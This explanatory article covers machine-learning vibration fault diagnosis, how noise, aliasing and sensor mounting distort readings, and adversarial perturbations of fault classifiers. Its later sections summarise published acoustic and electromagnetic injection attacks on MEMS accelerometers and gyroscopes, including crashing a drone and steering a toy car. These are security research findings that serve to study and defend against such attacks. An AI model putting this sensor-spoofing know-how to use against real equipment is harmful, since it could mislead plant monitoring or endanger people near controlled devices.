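# How disturbances enter vibration sensing and industrial control: electrical noise, sensor tampering and malware as sources of adversarial perturbations

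## From a vibrating machine to an automated decision

Vibration monitoring means judging the condition of a machine or structure from the way it shakes. A worn bearing or loosened bolt changes the motion of the parts around it, often well before anything breaks, and a sensor on the outside can detect the change. Engineers long compared such signals with fixed limits or read them by eye. Many now use machine-learning models trained on recordings of healthy and damaged equipment. *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* (2023) describes monitoring on the scale of thousands of machines, with sensors that send data to servers on site or in the cloud.

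A model of this kind receives only a list of numbers, so anything that alters those numbers on their way from the machine can alter the diagnosis, such as a pump on the same floor, a badly earthed cable or an intruder on the plant network. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deliberately mislead learned models, have found that quite small, carefully chosen alterations can be enough to mislead a model. Whether such alterations could arise in a working plant depends on the path the signal takes from the vibrating machine to the diagnosis.

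### One bearing, followed to the screen

Much of the field's test data comes from Case Western Reserve University, where engineers ran a 2-horsepower electric motor with good bearings and with bearings they had deliberately damaged. According to Case School of Engineering's *Bearing Data Center*, they cut faults between 0.007 and 0.040 inches across into the inner raceway, a ball or the outer raceway.

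Take a pit in the inner raceway, the ring that turns with the shaft. Every time a ball rolls over the pit there is a small impact, and the impact makes the structure between bearing and sensor ring. The rate of the impacts follows from geometry and shaft speed. For N balls of diameter D_B, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter D_P, with contact angle φ and a shaft turning f_r times a second, *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) gives

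$$f_{\text{inner}} = f_r\,\frac{N}{2}\left(1 + \frac{D_B}{D_P}\cos\phi\right), \qquad f_{\text{outer}} = f_r\,\frac{N}{2}\left(1 - \frac{D_B}{D_P}\cos\phi\right)$$

*Fault diagnosis of rolling element bearings with a spectrum searching method* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2015) lists these as 5.415 and 3.585 times shaft speed for the Case Western bearing. The unloaded motor turns at about 1,797 revolutions per minute, or 29.95 per second, so a pit in the inner race produces about 162 impacts a second. The impacts strengthen and weaken once per revolution as the pit moves through the loaded side of the bearing. The rest of the machine is also vibrating, and Li and colleagues describe the impacts as weak and usually buried in noise.

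The sensor is an accelerometer. A piezoelectric accelerometer contains a crystal that produces electric charge under force. A MEMS accelerometer is a chip in which a microscopic mass moves on springs. Both kinds respond to the acceleration of their own casing, whatever the cause. The Case Western engineers attached theirs to the motor housing with magnetic bases (Case School of Engineering, *Apparatus & Procedures*). An amplifier then strengthens the sensor's faint output, and a filter weakens the frequencies that the next stage cannot handle.

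The next stage is the analogue-to-digital converter, or ADC, which measures the voltage at regular intervals and rounds each measurement to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. It does not directly record changes that happen between measurements or are smaller than one level. The recorder at Case Western took 12,000 samples a second, and 48,000 for some runs. Soto-Ocampo, Mera and colleagues, who built a low-cost recorder for this kind of work, attribute the high price of such equipment to its accuracy, resolution, sampling frequency and number of channels.

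In a factory, the numbers may next reach a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a stored program and drives pumps, valves and motors. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes control loops from monitoring systems. In a control loop, the controller turns measurements into commands, over cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes. In a typical monitoring system, sensors are not directly connected to actuators, and a person analyses the values. A false reading in a control loop can therefore move a valve before anyone sees the reading, while a false diagnosis in a monitoring system causes damage through what maintenance staff do or fail to do in response.

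Plants also store the readings, commonly on a server called a data historian, and stored data can contain errors even without an attacker. In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026) found after several rounds of corrections that their "ball" and "inner race" classes both held recordings of the same inner-race fault, made at two sampling rates. Their healthy-motor files were sampled at four times the rate of the fault files, so 1,024 samples covered 21 milliseconds of a healthy motor but 85 milliseconds of a faulty one. A model could have used that difference to separate the two without learning to recognize bearing faults.

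Most systems cut a long recording into short windows before classifying it. They often reduce each window to a few statistics, which engineers call features. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues compute twelve features. Root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude measures the overall strength of the vibration, and crest factor is the highest peak divided by the RMS. Kurtosis is high when a signal has rare sharp spikes, such as those caused by impacts from a pit. Other methods isolate the frequency band in which the structure rings, trace the outline of the ringing and look for the fault's repetition rate in that outline.

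The classifier turns the features, or the raw window, into a label such as "inner-race fault", usually with a score. Published accuracy figures may be too high. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, cite a review in which 40 of 41 studies on the Case Western data had designs that could let a model recognise individual bearings from its training data. When other researchers used different bearings for training and testing, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to roughly 40–60%. Accuracy can also fall when operating conditions change. On a second dataset, Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues tested a model at a shaft speed absent from its training data, and it scored 40.64%, while answering "healthy" every time would have scored 50.03%. A wrong diagnosis alone is therefore poor evidence that anyone has interfered with the system.

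The label appears on an operator display, or HMI (human-machine interface), where staff see readings and alarms and give commands. Developers have begun to insert a large language model before the display to combine the classifier's output with alarms, manuals and maintenance notes. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven such models on data from a simulated chemical plant. On their own, a conventional classifier was right in 83.33% of cases and the language models in 64.67%. When the language models were given the classifier's label, they reached 77.43%, still below the classifier alone. In 99 cases the language models had first been right and the classifier wrong, and in 15 of these they gave up the right answer after seeing the wrong label. The tests involved no attacker, but they give little reason to rely on the added model as a safeguard. In 295 cases the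 language models had first been wrong and the classifier right, and in 140 of these they failed to adopt the correct label.

### Where a disturbance can enter

One line of shorthand covers the path as far as the model's input:

$$r = Q\big(g(s + f) + n\big) + m$$

Here r is the reading that reaches the model and s is the true motion of the machine. Added motion at the sensor is f. The gain of the sensor and amplifier is g, electrical disturbance in the wiring and circuits is n, Q stands for digitisation by the ADC, and m is any change to the data after that. An undisturbed reading would be Q(gs). The perturbation is the difference between the two, and while the voltage stays within the converter's range and the rounding steps are fine it comes to roughly

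$$r - Q(gs) \approx gf + n + m$$

Each channel, or physical or digital route for a perturbation, changes a different term. Added motion f passes through the sensor, amplifier and filter, so it reaches the data only in the form they let through. Electrical disturbance n skips the sensor's mechanics, so a better mounting does not reduce it, but it still passes through the converter. A change m comes after all the hardware, so it can take any value the file format can store, including values that no machine could produce by moving. A result for one term does not carry over to another, because a pattern computed as m may not correspond to any motion or voltage that the hardware would pass on.

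The model receives only r. If r contains an odd component, that single number is not enough to determine whether f, n or m introduced it. Identifying the source requires more information, such as readings from a second sensor or an untouched copy of the data.

The shorthand is a simplification. Real gain varies with frequency, and the approximation above fails when an overloaded amplifier flattens the peaks of its signal. A loose mounting or an ageing amplifier can also alter g while f, n and m are all zero. If g doubles, RMS doubles but crest factor and kurtosis stay the same. The equation also doesn't cover a wrong label in a training file, like the one that Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues found, because the label doesn't change r.

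### Decibels and aliasing

Engineers usually state the size of a disturbance relative to the signal, as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

$$\text{SNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{disturbance}}}$$

At 0 dB the signal and the disturbance have equal power. At 20 dB the signal has a hundred times the power of the disturbance and ten times its amplitude. Below 0 dB the disturbance is stronger. Li and colleagues simulated a bearing fault at −10 dB, with ten times as much noise power as signal power. Their method still recovered the fault's repetition rate because the fault's energy is concentrated at a regular series of frequencies, while random noise is spread over all frequencies. The ratio measures only relative size, but a disturbance's effect on a model also depends on its shape. A large disturbance may do no harm, and two disturbances with the same decibel figure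 can have quite different effects.

Sampling creates a problem of its own. Suppose an ADC takes 320 samples a second and its input is a pure tone of 330 hertz (cycles per second). Between one sample and the next the tone completes 330/320 cycles, one full cycle plus 1/32 of another. Full cycles leave no mark on the samples. What remains is a steady advance of 1/32 of a cycle per sample, exactly what a 10 Hz tone would give:

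$$\sin\!\left(2\pi\cdot 330\cdot\frac{k}{320}\right) = \sin\!\left(2\pi k + 2\pi\cdot 10\cdot\frac{k}{320}\right) = \sin\!\left(2\pi\cdot 10\cdot\frac{k}{320}\right)$$

for every whole-numbered sample k. The recording shows a slow 10 Hz vibration that never took place. This is aliasing, and it threatens every frequency above half the sampling rate, here 160 Hz. No later processing can tell the false tone from a real one by looking at the samples, so the remedy has to come before the ADC, in the form of a filter that weakens the high frequencies. Practical filters cut off gradually, and designers commonly sample faster than theory requires to leave a margin.

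### Wrong answers and what they cost

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. In *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack*, Champneys, Green and colleagues (2021) require that the model M gives label y for input x and a different, wrong label y′ for x′, and that x and x′ mean the same to a human observer. The last condition comes from image recognition, where anyone can confirm that a picture still shows a cat. It is harder to apply to vibration because hardly anybody can see damage in a raw waveform. Champneys and colleagues answer that a trained engineer can read natural frequencies and damping from a plot of how a structure responds at each frequency, and would notice if the plot looked wrong. NIST (2025) allows a looser test, which requires only that the changed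 input be close to the original by some measure of distance.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "healthy" for a bearing with a cracked race. The two are the same if the model has only two labels.

For the plant, the direction of the error matters a great deal. A missed fault can let damage grow until something fails. A false alarm costs an inspection, perhaps some lost production. Vieira and colleagues consider missed faults significantly more expensive in industrial maintenance, and they object to accuracy as a measure because it treats both errors alike. If a share p of bearings is faulty,

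$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (1-p)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate} - p\cdot\text{miss rate}$$

If ten bearings in a thousand are faulty, a model that labels every bearing healthy is 99% accurate but finds no faults. A model that misses one faulty bearing in ten and raises a false alarm on one healthy bearing in twenty is only about 95% accurate but far more useful. However, it raises around 50 false alarms for the nine faults it finds. For most classifiers, someone at the plant has to set a score threshold that trades missed faults against false alarms.

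A single false alarm therefore does little harm, but Champneys and colleagues point out that repeated ones erode confidence in a monitoring system. They think that either false alarms or missed faults, left unaddressed, would probably make the system useless in the long run. If staff had already stopped believing the alarms, an attacker would not have to hide a real fault for it to go unnoticed.

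### Four sources of noise

Chen and Yan (2021) were among the first to apply adversarial methods to machine vibration. *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* lists four ways noise could arise in practice: the mechanical movement of electrical appliances, the circuits of the equipment, a computer virus that changes the original data, and an external force on the sensors.

Three of these fit the shorthand directly: circuits contribute n, a virus changes m and force on a sensor adds f. Mechanical movement is harder to place. A neighbouring machine that shakes the floor adds f, but if the monitored motor moves differently because its load has changed, the difference belongs to s. The reading is then correct, and a model that misjudges it has made an ordinary mistake. The list also mixes accidents with attacks. Movement and circuit noise are present in every plant, whereas the virus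 and the force on the sensor, as Chen and Yan describe them, are malicious. The list omits deliberate electromagnetic interference, which would enter as n.

Chen and Yan name these sources but test none of them. They computed changes in software, with full knowledge of the models, and added them to samples from the Case Western recordings. In the shorthand, this tests only m. The models misclassified most of the altered signals when any wrong label counted as a success, but the experiments don't show whether vibration, circuit noise or a push on the sensor could produce the same changes.

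They use the same scale for accidents and attacks. Their "attack cost" is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of signal energy to noise energy, so multiplying it by ten gives decibels. A higher cost therefore means a weaker disturbance, the opposite of what the name suggests. They justify the measure as the outside energy that acts on the source of the vibration. But they had rescaled their signals to lie between 0 and 1, which shifts a waveform centered on zero so that it is centered on a positive value. If they computed the energy after rescaling, as the set-up implies, that constant offset counts as signal, and the disturbances were larger relative to the actual vibration than the reported costs indicate.

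## Machine movement and electrical noise when nobody is attacking

Machine movement and circuit noise are the first two entries on Chen and Yan's list. The harm they do depends largely on their spectrum, meaning how their power is spread over frequencies, and on how closely they resemble the patterns a model has learned to detect.

### Movement that is real but unwanted

Most plant machinery turns at a fairly steady rate, so the motion f that a neighbouring machine adds usually appears as narrow lines in the spectrum, at that machine's shaft speed and its multiples. Switching the machine off is a good way to test whether it is the source. *Sensor fusion on MagAO-X* (2026) reports that, on a telescope, accelerometers and an optical sensor both showed a strong line at 1 Hz, which disappeared once the team disabled unnecessary updates to an actuation system. The added motion may also come from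 another part of the same machine. The Case Western motor has a bearing at each end, and Vieira and colleagues left out the recordings in which both were healthy, partly because each sensor might have picked up vibration from the opposite bearing.

Load and speed change the true motion s. A load of 1 horsepower slows the Case Western motor from about 1,797 to 1,772 revolutions per minute, which lowers the impact rate of an inner-race pit from 162 to 160 a second. The speed of adjustable-speed machines can change much more. Speed also changes the strength of the vibration, sometimes abruptly, when a multiple of shaft speed matches a resonant frequency of the structure. Temperature acts more slowly. It changes s by altering the lubricant and clearances, and it changes g, the sensitivity of the sensor and amplifier. Any drift in the amplifier's zero level adds power close to 0 Hz.

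A loose sensor also changes g, by different amounts at different frequencies. The sensor and its mounting behave like a mass on a spring, and a softer attachment lowers their resonant frequency. Vibration near that frequency reads too strong, and vibration well above it reads too weak. *Measurement of the intrinsic sensitivity for a single-ended accelerometer* (Shimoda, Kokuyama and Nozato, 2025) notes that even in calibration laboratories, measured sensitivity above 10 kHz changes with the mounting conditions. Case Western's recordings at 12,000 samples a second reach only 6 kHz and are largely unaffected, but those at 48,000 reach 24 kHz. A sensor loose enough to rattle is worse, because each knock is a short impact with a broad spectrum, much like the impacts from a pitted bearing.

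### Noise from circuits, cables and the converter

Heat keeps the electrons in every resistor in random motion, and this produces a small fluctuating voltage. Its RMS value is

$$V = \sqrt{4kTRB}$$

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T the absolute temperature, R the resistance and B the bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the circuit lets through. A resistor of 10 kilohms at 300 K, in a circuit with a bandwidth of 10 kHz, gives

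$$\sqrt{4 \times 1.38\times10^{-23} \times 300 \times 10^4 \times 10^4} \approx 1.3\ \text{microvolts}.$$

This thermal noise is part of n. It is white, meaning it has equal power at all frequencies, and its values follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution.

Transistors and other components add flicker noise, which is also part of n. Its power per hertz is roughly proportional to 1/frequency, so it matters most for slow machinery, such as the main bearing of a wind turbine. The noise power between two frequencies depends only on their ratio, so there is about as much between 1 and 10 Hz as between 1 and 10 kHz.

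Power cables induce mains hum in nearby sensor cables, at 50 or 60 Hz and its multiples. Some of this hum is hard to tell from vibration. The unloaded Case Western motor turns 29.95 times a second, so vibration at twice shaft speed, which engineers often read as a sign of misalignment, appears at 59.9 Hz, only 0.1 Hz below the American mains frequency. Separating the two takes a recording of about ten seconds, and many classifiers work on windows of well under one second, which are too short to distinguish them.

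Ground loops produce a similar spectrum. When the sensor casing and the recorder are earthed separately, the two earths are seldom at exactly the same voltage, so a current flows between them along the cable. This current adds a voltage to the signal, mostly at mains frequency and its multiples, but also at the frequencies of any other currents the plant's machines leak into the earth. Insulating the sensor from the machine breaks the loop.

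Electronic motor drives control a motor's speed by switching its supply on and off, typically thousands of times a second. The abrupt switching produces electrical interference at multiples of the switching rate and at nearby frequencies that shift with motor speed. Nearby sensor cables pick this up as noise, n. If the interference enters after the anti-aliasing filter, sampling can turn it into a false low-frequency tone. An attacker can exploit the same weakness with deliberate electromagnetic interference.

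The converter adds the last error, inside Q. Rounding to levels a step Δ apart leaves an error e that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, provided the signal sweeps across many steps. Its RMS value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2\,de} = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{12}}$$

A 16-bit converter divides a 10-volt range into 65,536 steps of 153 microvolts each, so its quantisation noise is about 44 microvolts, or 34 times the thermal noise calculated above. An amplifier with a gain of 100 between the resistor and the converter would reverse the comparison, because it would raise the thermal noise to about 130 microvolts without changing the quantisation noise. Quantisation noise has a nearly flat spectrum when the signal spans many steps, but when the signal spans only a few, the error repeats with it and creates false harmonics.

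A vibration signal of 1 volt RMS at this converter would be 87 dB above the quantisation noise. Researchers who test models against noise usually use signal-to-noise ratios near 0 dB, where the noise is about as strong as the signal. A recorder that is working properly can't produce that much noise, so these tests better represent loud surroundings or severe interference.

### Why random noise is a weak adversary

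Suppose a model takes a window x of d samples and decides by the sign of a weighted sum, w·x + b. A perturbation r changes the sum by w·r. For a given length of r, the change is greatest when r points along w or directly against it, because then every sample moves the way its own weight requires. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary between the two answers therefore has length

$$\|r^*\| = \frac{|w\cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}$$

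Now take a direction at random, as a vector v of length 1, and ask how far along it the window has to move. Only the part of v that lies along w has any effect. The squares of v's components add up to 1, and no direction is favoured, so the square of the component along w averages 1/d. The component itself is typically about 1/√d in size. If t is the required length,

$$t\,\frac{\|w\|}{\sqrt d} \approx |w\cdot x + b| \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t \approx \sqrt d\,\|r^*\|$$

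Chen and Yan's windows have 2,048 samples, so random noise needs about 45 times the amplitude of the worst-case perturbation (the square root of 2,048) to reach the boundary. That is roughly 2,000 times the power, or 33 dB more. If a worst-case change 30 dB below the signal is enough to flip the answer, random noise typically has to be 3 dB above the signal. Half of all random draws also move the sum away from the boundary.

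Real networks have curved boundaries. This matters because a random perturbation has to travel about 45 times as far, and over that distance the boundary may bend towards the window or away from it. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) measure the curvature by finding, at each point of the boundary, the largest ball that touches it there without crossing it, on the side with less room. The curvature κ is one divided by the smallest of these balls' radii along the whole boundary.

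They also cover cases between pure chance and the worst case. Imagine m random patterns that a disturbance may mix in any proportions, and let r_S be the shortest mixture that changes the answer. For boundaries that are flat enough, they prove that with high probability

$$0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac dm} \;\le\; \frac{\|r_S\|}{\|r^*\|} \;\le\; 1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac dm}$$

The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and the chosen probability, but not on d. With m = 1, the disturbance is limited to a single random direction and the ratio is on the order of √d. The disturbance can take any direction when m = d, which is the worst case.

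The guarantee is loose for a single random direction. Even for a linear classifier with two classes, the bounds at 90% probability put the factor for 2,048 samples between about 14 and 1,500. For a curved boundary, the proof also requires κ‖r*‖ to be no more than (0.2/ζ₂)(m/d). With m = 1 and d = 2048, the boundary can curve no more sharply than a ball whose radius is over 10,000 times the window's distance from the boundary, so it must be practically flat.

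The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. Fawzi and colleagues tested four image classifiers on 1,000 images each, with m ranging from d down to d/100, and the average ratio was always within 10% of √(d/m). Slices through the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes met. Applying the result to vibration networks is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. However, the factor is only 10 when m is d/100, so someone who can control just a few patterns gets much of the benefit of controlling all of them.

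### Accuracy as the noise rises

Recent measurements on bearings are consistent with random noise being a weak adversarial perturbation. Ding and Jia (2026), in *A Time-Frequency Dual-Domain Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, added white noise to Case Western recordings at signal-to-noise ratios down to −4 dB, where the noise has 2.5 times the power of the signal. Their network uses both the waveform and the spectrum of each 21-millisecond window to classify it into one of ten conditions. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Net*, went down to −8 dB on recordings from Paderborn University, with three conditions. They also tested Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise.

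| Model, data and noise | No added noise | −4 dB | −8 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Jia, full network, Case Western, Gaussian | 99.75% | 92.50% | not tested |
| Ding and Jia, simpler baseline, same data and noise | 96.04% | 85.26% | not tested |
| Lee and colleagues, Paderborn, Gaussian | 100% | 97.76% | 96.50% |
| Lee and colleagues, Paderborn, Laplace | 100% | 97.86% | 97.10% |

At 0 dB, Lee and colleagues still report 99.4% with Gaussian noise. The two datasets differ in difficulty, so the table doesn't rank the networks. Special designs also help less than you would expect from their names. On Ding and Jia's data at −4 dB, an older network whose main feature is a wide first filter came within 1.09 percentage points of their own network, while one with a built-in denoising step reached only 84.92%.

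These figures come from favourable conditions. Ding and Jia added random noise to their training data, so the disturbance was not new to the network. Lee and colleagues switch to a different version of their noise-removal stage when noise is stronger than signal, which assumes that the plant's noise level is known. Both teams split their data by window rather than by bearing, so windows from the same bearing could appear in both training and testing.

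Vieira and colleagues isolated the effect of that last choice, also on Paderborn data. They tested the same trained network on different recordings, without adding noise. They measured AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen faulty example above one without the fault. Guessing gives 50%. On repeat recordings of bearings from the training set, the network scored 98.6–100%, depending on how they presented the signal. On bearings that weren't in the training set, it scored 54–77%. AUROC and accuracy aren't interchangeable, but a new bearing seems to be a much harder test than several decibels of white noise.

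White noise is also an easy kind of noise to handle. Neither study added hum, drive interference or vibration from neighbouring machines, all of which concentrate their power in narrow frequency bands.

### When ordinary disturbances cause systematic errors

The factor of √d assumes that the disturbance is unrelated to the model's weights, and a structured disturbance can violate this by accident. Suppose a model relies on a band that makes up about 1% of the spectrum, or some 20 of the 2,048 dimensions, and a disturbance happens to put all its power there. Its component along w is then typically 1/√20 of its size instead of 1/√2048, and the factor drops from 45 to about 4.5 (13 dB). A pump could come close to this if its speed happened to put most of its vibration in that band.

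Even white noise acts systematically on a model that works with features. Independent noise always adds power, so at 0 dB it raises the RMS by about 41% in window after window. If it is Gaussian, it also pulls kurtosis towards 3, the value for a Gaussian signal:

$$K_{\text{noisy}} - 3 = (K - 3)\left(\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{signal}} + P_{\text{noise}}}\right)^2$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) falls to a quarter of its original value, so a spiky fault signal with a kurtosis of 7 measures about 4. Any model that uses high kurtosis as evidence of impacts will then be more likely to miss faults.

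Ding and Jia's errors were also skewed toward one mistake, although their network works on whole windows and the added noise was random. At −4 dB it misclassified 89 of 1,187 test windows, and in 41 of those it labelled a 0.014-inch outer-race fault as a 0.007-inch ball fault. They attribute this partly to the short window, which can't resolve frequencies less than about 47 Hz apart. The outer-race rate (about 106 Hz) and the ball's spin rate (about 70 Hz) differ by only about 36 Hz. The noise seems to have exposed an existing weakness. It caused no false alarms, since every healthy window was still labelled correctly.

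A bias is worse when it persists, because averaging doesn't remove it. Averaging a model's scores over 100 windows cuts the effect of independent noise by a factor of ten, but if a ground loop or a loose mounting shifts every score the same way, that shift remains after averaging, possibly for months.

Disturbances missing from the training data can do the most damage, and a change of speed is enough. *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* (2025) warns that speed changes introduce strong features that can obscure the fault pattern. In *Correcting Domain Shifts in Electric Motor Vibration Data for Unseen Operating Conditions*, Wheat, Habibi and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to separate healthy from damaged bearings in an electric motor. They then tested it on bearings it had not seen, at speeds at least 1,000 revolutions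 per minute away from those in training. Features from the ordinary spectrum gave 58% accuracy. Features from the outline of the ringing gave 34%, which is worse than random guessing and hard to explain by random error.

Their remedy uses the known speed and load to correct the features. They choose the length of each window so that it covers a fixed number of shaft turns, which puts the multiples of shaft speed in the same place at every speed. Then they fit, on healthy data only, how each feature varies with speed and load, and remove that variation. Accuracy rose to 94%. The test bearings were as unfamiliar as before, so speed and load probably account for most of the earlier failure. But there were only six bearings, and all the remaining errors came from one healthy bearing at one speed. The method also needs steady running within the range of speeds and loads used in training.

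Some vibration records are unusable. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines*, collected 57,643 hand-labelled records from 12 wind farms. They list sensor malfunction, shutdowns and abnormal acquisition among the causes of bad data, which they say can lead to false alarms and missed faults. Most of the bad records were easy to spot, since RMS alone separated good from bad with 97.87% accuracy, and seven features together reached 99.24%. Their error rates imply that about three quarters of the collection was bad by their definition, so it can't show how common such records are in normal service.

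Interference in the training data is harder to notice. Vieira and colleagues warn that if all the fault recordings in a dataset contain interference that the healthy recordings lack, a model may learn the interference instead of the fault. For example, if engineers recorded the damaged bearings while a nearby motor drive was running and the healthy ones while it was off, the model could score perfectly on test data from the same sessions. In service, it might report a fault whenever the drive started and classify a cracked bearing as healthy when the drive was off.

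## Sound, force and electromagnetic interference acting on sensors

An attacker can deliberately cause most of the disturbances that affect a sensor by accident. The attacker only needs a way to get energy to the sensor or its wiring, not access to the plant's computers. Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, trace the problem to the sensing element, which responds to a fake physical input just as it responds to a real one. Encryption doesn't help because it protects the reading as it crosses the network, and by then the reading is already false.

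The simplest way to disturb an accelerometer is to tap its casing or fix something that vibrates next to it, which adds to f in the shorthand r = Q(g(s + f) + n) + m. The sensor is working correctly, because its casing really did move, but the reading misrepresents the machine's motion. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) excludes such cases from its survey, along with heating a temperature sensor with a flame. Force also has to travel through solid material, and *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have seldom used it. Most published work concerns sensors that report motion even though their casing hardly moves.

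### How sound becomes acceleration

The circuits of a MEMS accelerometer work out acceleration from how far the mass has moved against its springs. When the chip accelerates slowly at a rate a, the mass lags behind by

$$d = \frac{a}{\omega_0^2}$$

where ω₀ is 2π times the resonant frequency, the rate at which the mass would swing if something plucked it. Sound is a fluctuating pressure, and it can push on the mass too. For a push of amplitude F at angular frequency ω, with spring stiffness k, the mass swings by

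$$d = \frac{F/k}{\sqrt{(1-u^2)^2 + (2\zeta u)^2}}, \qquad u = \frac{\omega}{\omega_0}$$

The damping ratio ζ describes how quickly friction and air stop the swinging. At resonance (u = 1), the mass swings 1/(2ζ) times as far as it would under a slow push of the same strength, or fifty times as far when ζ = 0.01. Away from resonance, ordinary sound moves the mass very little, so the acoustic attacks on motion sensors all depend on this peak.

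Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Siren Song*, treat the measured acceleration as the true acceleration plus an acoustic term:

$$a_{\text{measured}}(t) = a_{\text{true}}(t) + \alpha A\cos(2\pi F_a t + \phi)$$

Here A is the amplitude of the sound, F_a is its frequency and φ is its phase. α is the fraction of the sound that takes effect, which reaches 1 at resonance. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues presented the model in *WALNUT* (2017) and checked it by playing sound at an accelerometer while shaking it. The output was the sum of the two signals. In the shorthand, the acoustic term belongs to f, although the casing stays still.

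The sensor's electronics should remove this term, because it oscillates much faster than the motion the sensor is meant to measure. Trippel and colleagues found two reasons they often don't.

One is a filter that lets some of the oscillation through to the ADC. As with the false 10 Hz tone described earlier, sampling then converts a fast signal into a slow one. If the sound completes exactly N full cycles between samples, every sample catches the wave at the same point:

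$$a_{\text{measured}}(t_k) = a_{\text{true}}(t_k) + \alpha A\cos(2\pi N k + \phi) = a_{\text{true}}(t_k) + \alpha A\cos\phi$$

The oscillation has become a constant, and a chip lying still on a table appears to accelerate steadily.

The other is the amplifier. It cannot produce a voltage beyond its supply, so it flattens the peaks of a very strong signal. If it flattens the tops more than the bottoms, the average is no longer zero. Even a slight curvature in its response has this effect. Suppose the output is v + cv² for an input v = A cos ωt. The squared part gives

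$$cA^2\cos^2\omega t = \frac{cA^2}{2} + \frac{cA^2}{2}\cos 2\omega t$$

A later filter can remove the second term, but the first is a constant offset that passes through. If the interference slowly grows and fades, so does the offset, and the recording contains a slow waveform that doesn't correspond to any motion. Radio interference can produce false readings in the same way, without moving the mass.

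### Disruption, bias and control

An attacker who disrupts a sensor makes its reading useless but cannot choose what replaces it. *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019) describes this attacker as able to switch the corrupted signal on and off but not to shape it. Biasing a sensor means pushing its readings in a chosen direction while they still reflect the true motion. Controlling it means imposing chosen values for long enough to matter. Trippel and colleagues use the terms slightly differently. Their "output biasing" is a fluctuating false reading that gets past a weak filter and that they could steer for short periods. Their "output control" is a steady shift produced by a clipping amplifier.

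For a model that diagnoses vibration, disruption may be enough. A pure tone has a kurtosis of 1.5. If a tone is added at equal power to a fault signal with a kurtosis of 7, the excess kurtosis of the sum is

$$(7-3)\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 + (1.5-3)\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 \approx 0.6$$

so the window measures about 3.6, close to the 3 of featureless noise. A model that relies on spikes could miss the fault, although the attacker controlled nothing except the switch. The RMS would rise, though, and that might well trigger some other alarm.

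A steady offset, the most useful result for someone attacking a phone, would do little here, since vibration analysis usually subtracts the average first.

A single tone is also a weak attack on a model that reads the raw waveform. A tone at a fixed frequency can combine only two patterns, a sine and a cosine, while a window of Chen and Yan's length has 2,048 independent ones. A tone with no special relation to the model's weights would therefore need roughly 32 times the amplitude of the worst-case perturbation, by the √(d/m) relation of Fawzi and colleagues. A tone in a band the model relies on would need much less.

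### Gyroscopes, accelerometers and working devices

Between 2015 and 2018, three studies progressed from disrupting sensors to coming close to controlling them. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues studied gyroscopes, which measure rotation and contain a constantly vibrating mass. Trippel and colleagues then studied accelerometers. In *Injected and Delivered* (2018), Tu, Lin and colleagues tested finished products with the sensors still inside.

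| Study | Tested | Affected | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 15 kinds of MEMS gyroscope | 7 (47%) | Disruption |
| Trippel and colleagues | 20 models of MEMS accelerometer | 15 (75%) gave fluctuating false readings, 13 (65%) steady ones | Brief steering through weak filters, lasting control through clipping amplifiers |
| Tu and colleagues | 25 devices with MEMS motion sensors | 23 (92%) | "Implicit control" of 17 (68%) |

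Sound made the output of seven kinds of gyroscope fluctuate dozens of times more than normal. More kinds may be susceptible, because five of the eight that didn't respond have a resonance listed in their datasheets, which the test may have failed to excite. Son and colleagues also played sound at two drones, and one of the drones lost control and crashed in all 20 trials.

A drone is unusually vulnerable to false gyroscope readings because it continuously adjusts its flight in response to them. Xiao and colleagues explain that this feedback compensates for many ordinary disturbances, but when the sensor itself is wrong, the controller corrects an error that doesn't exist and so creates a real one. A system that only monitors a pump has no such feedback loop, so a false reading can't make the pump shake.

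Trippel and colleagues used sound to make a fitness tracker count 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes without anyone walking. They also drove a toy car by playing a sound file over the speaker of the phone that steered it. The second attack needs no extra equipment near the target, because the phone already has a speaker beside the sensor.

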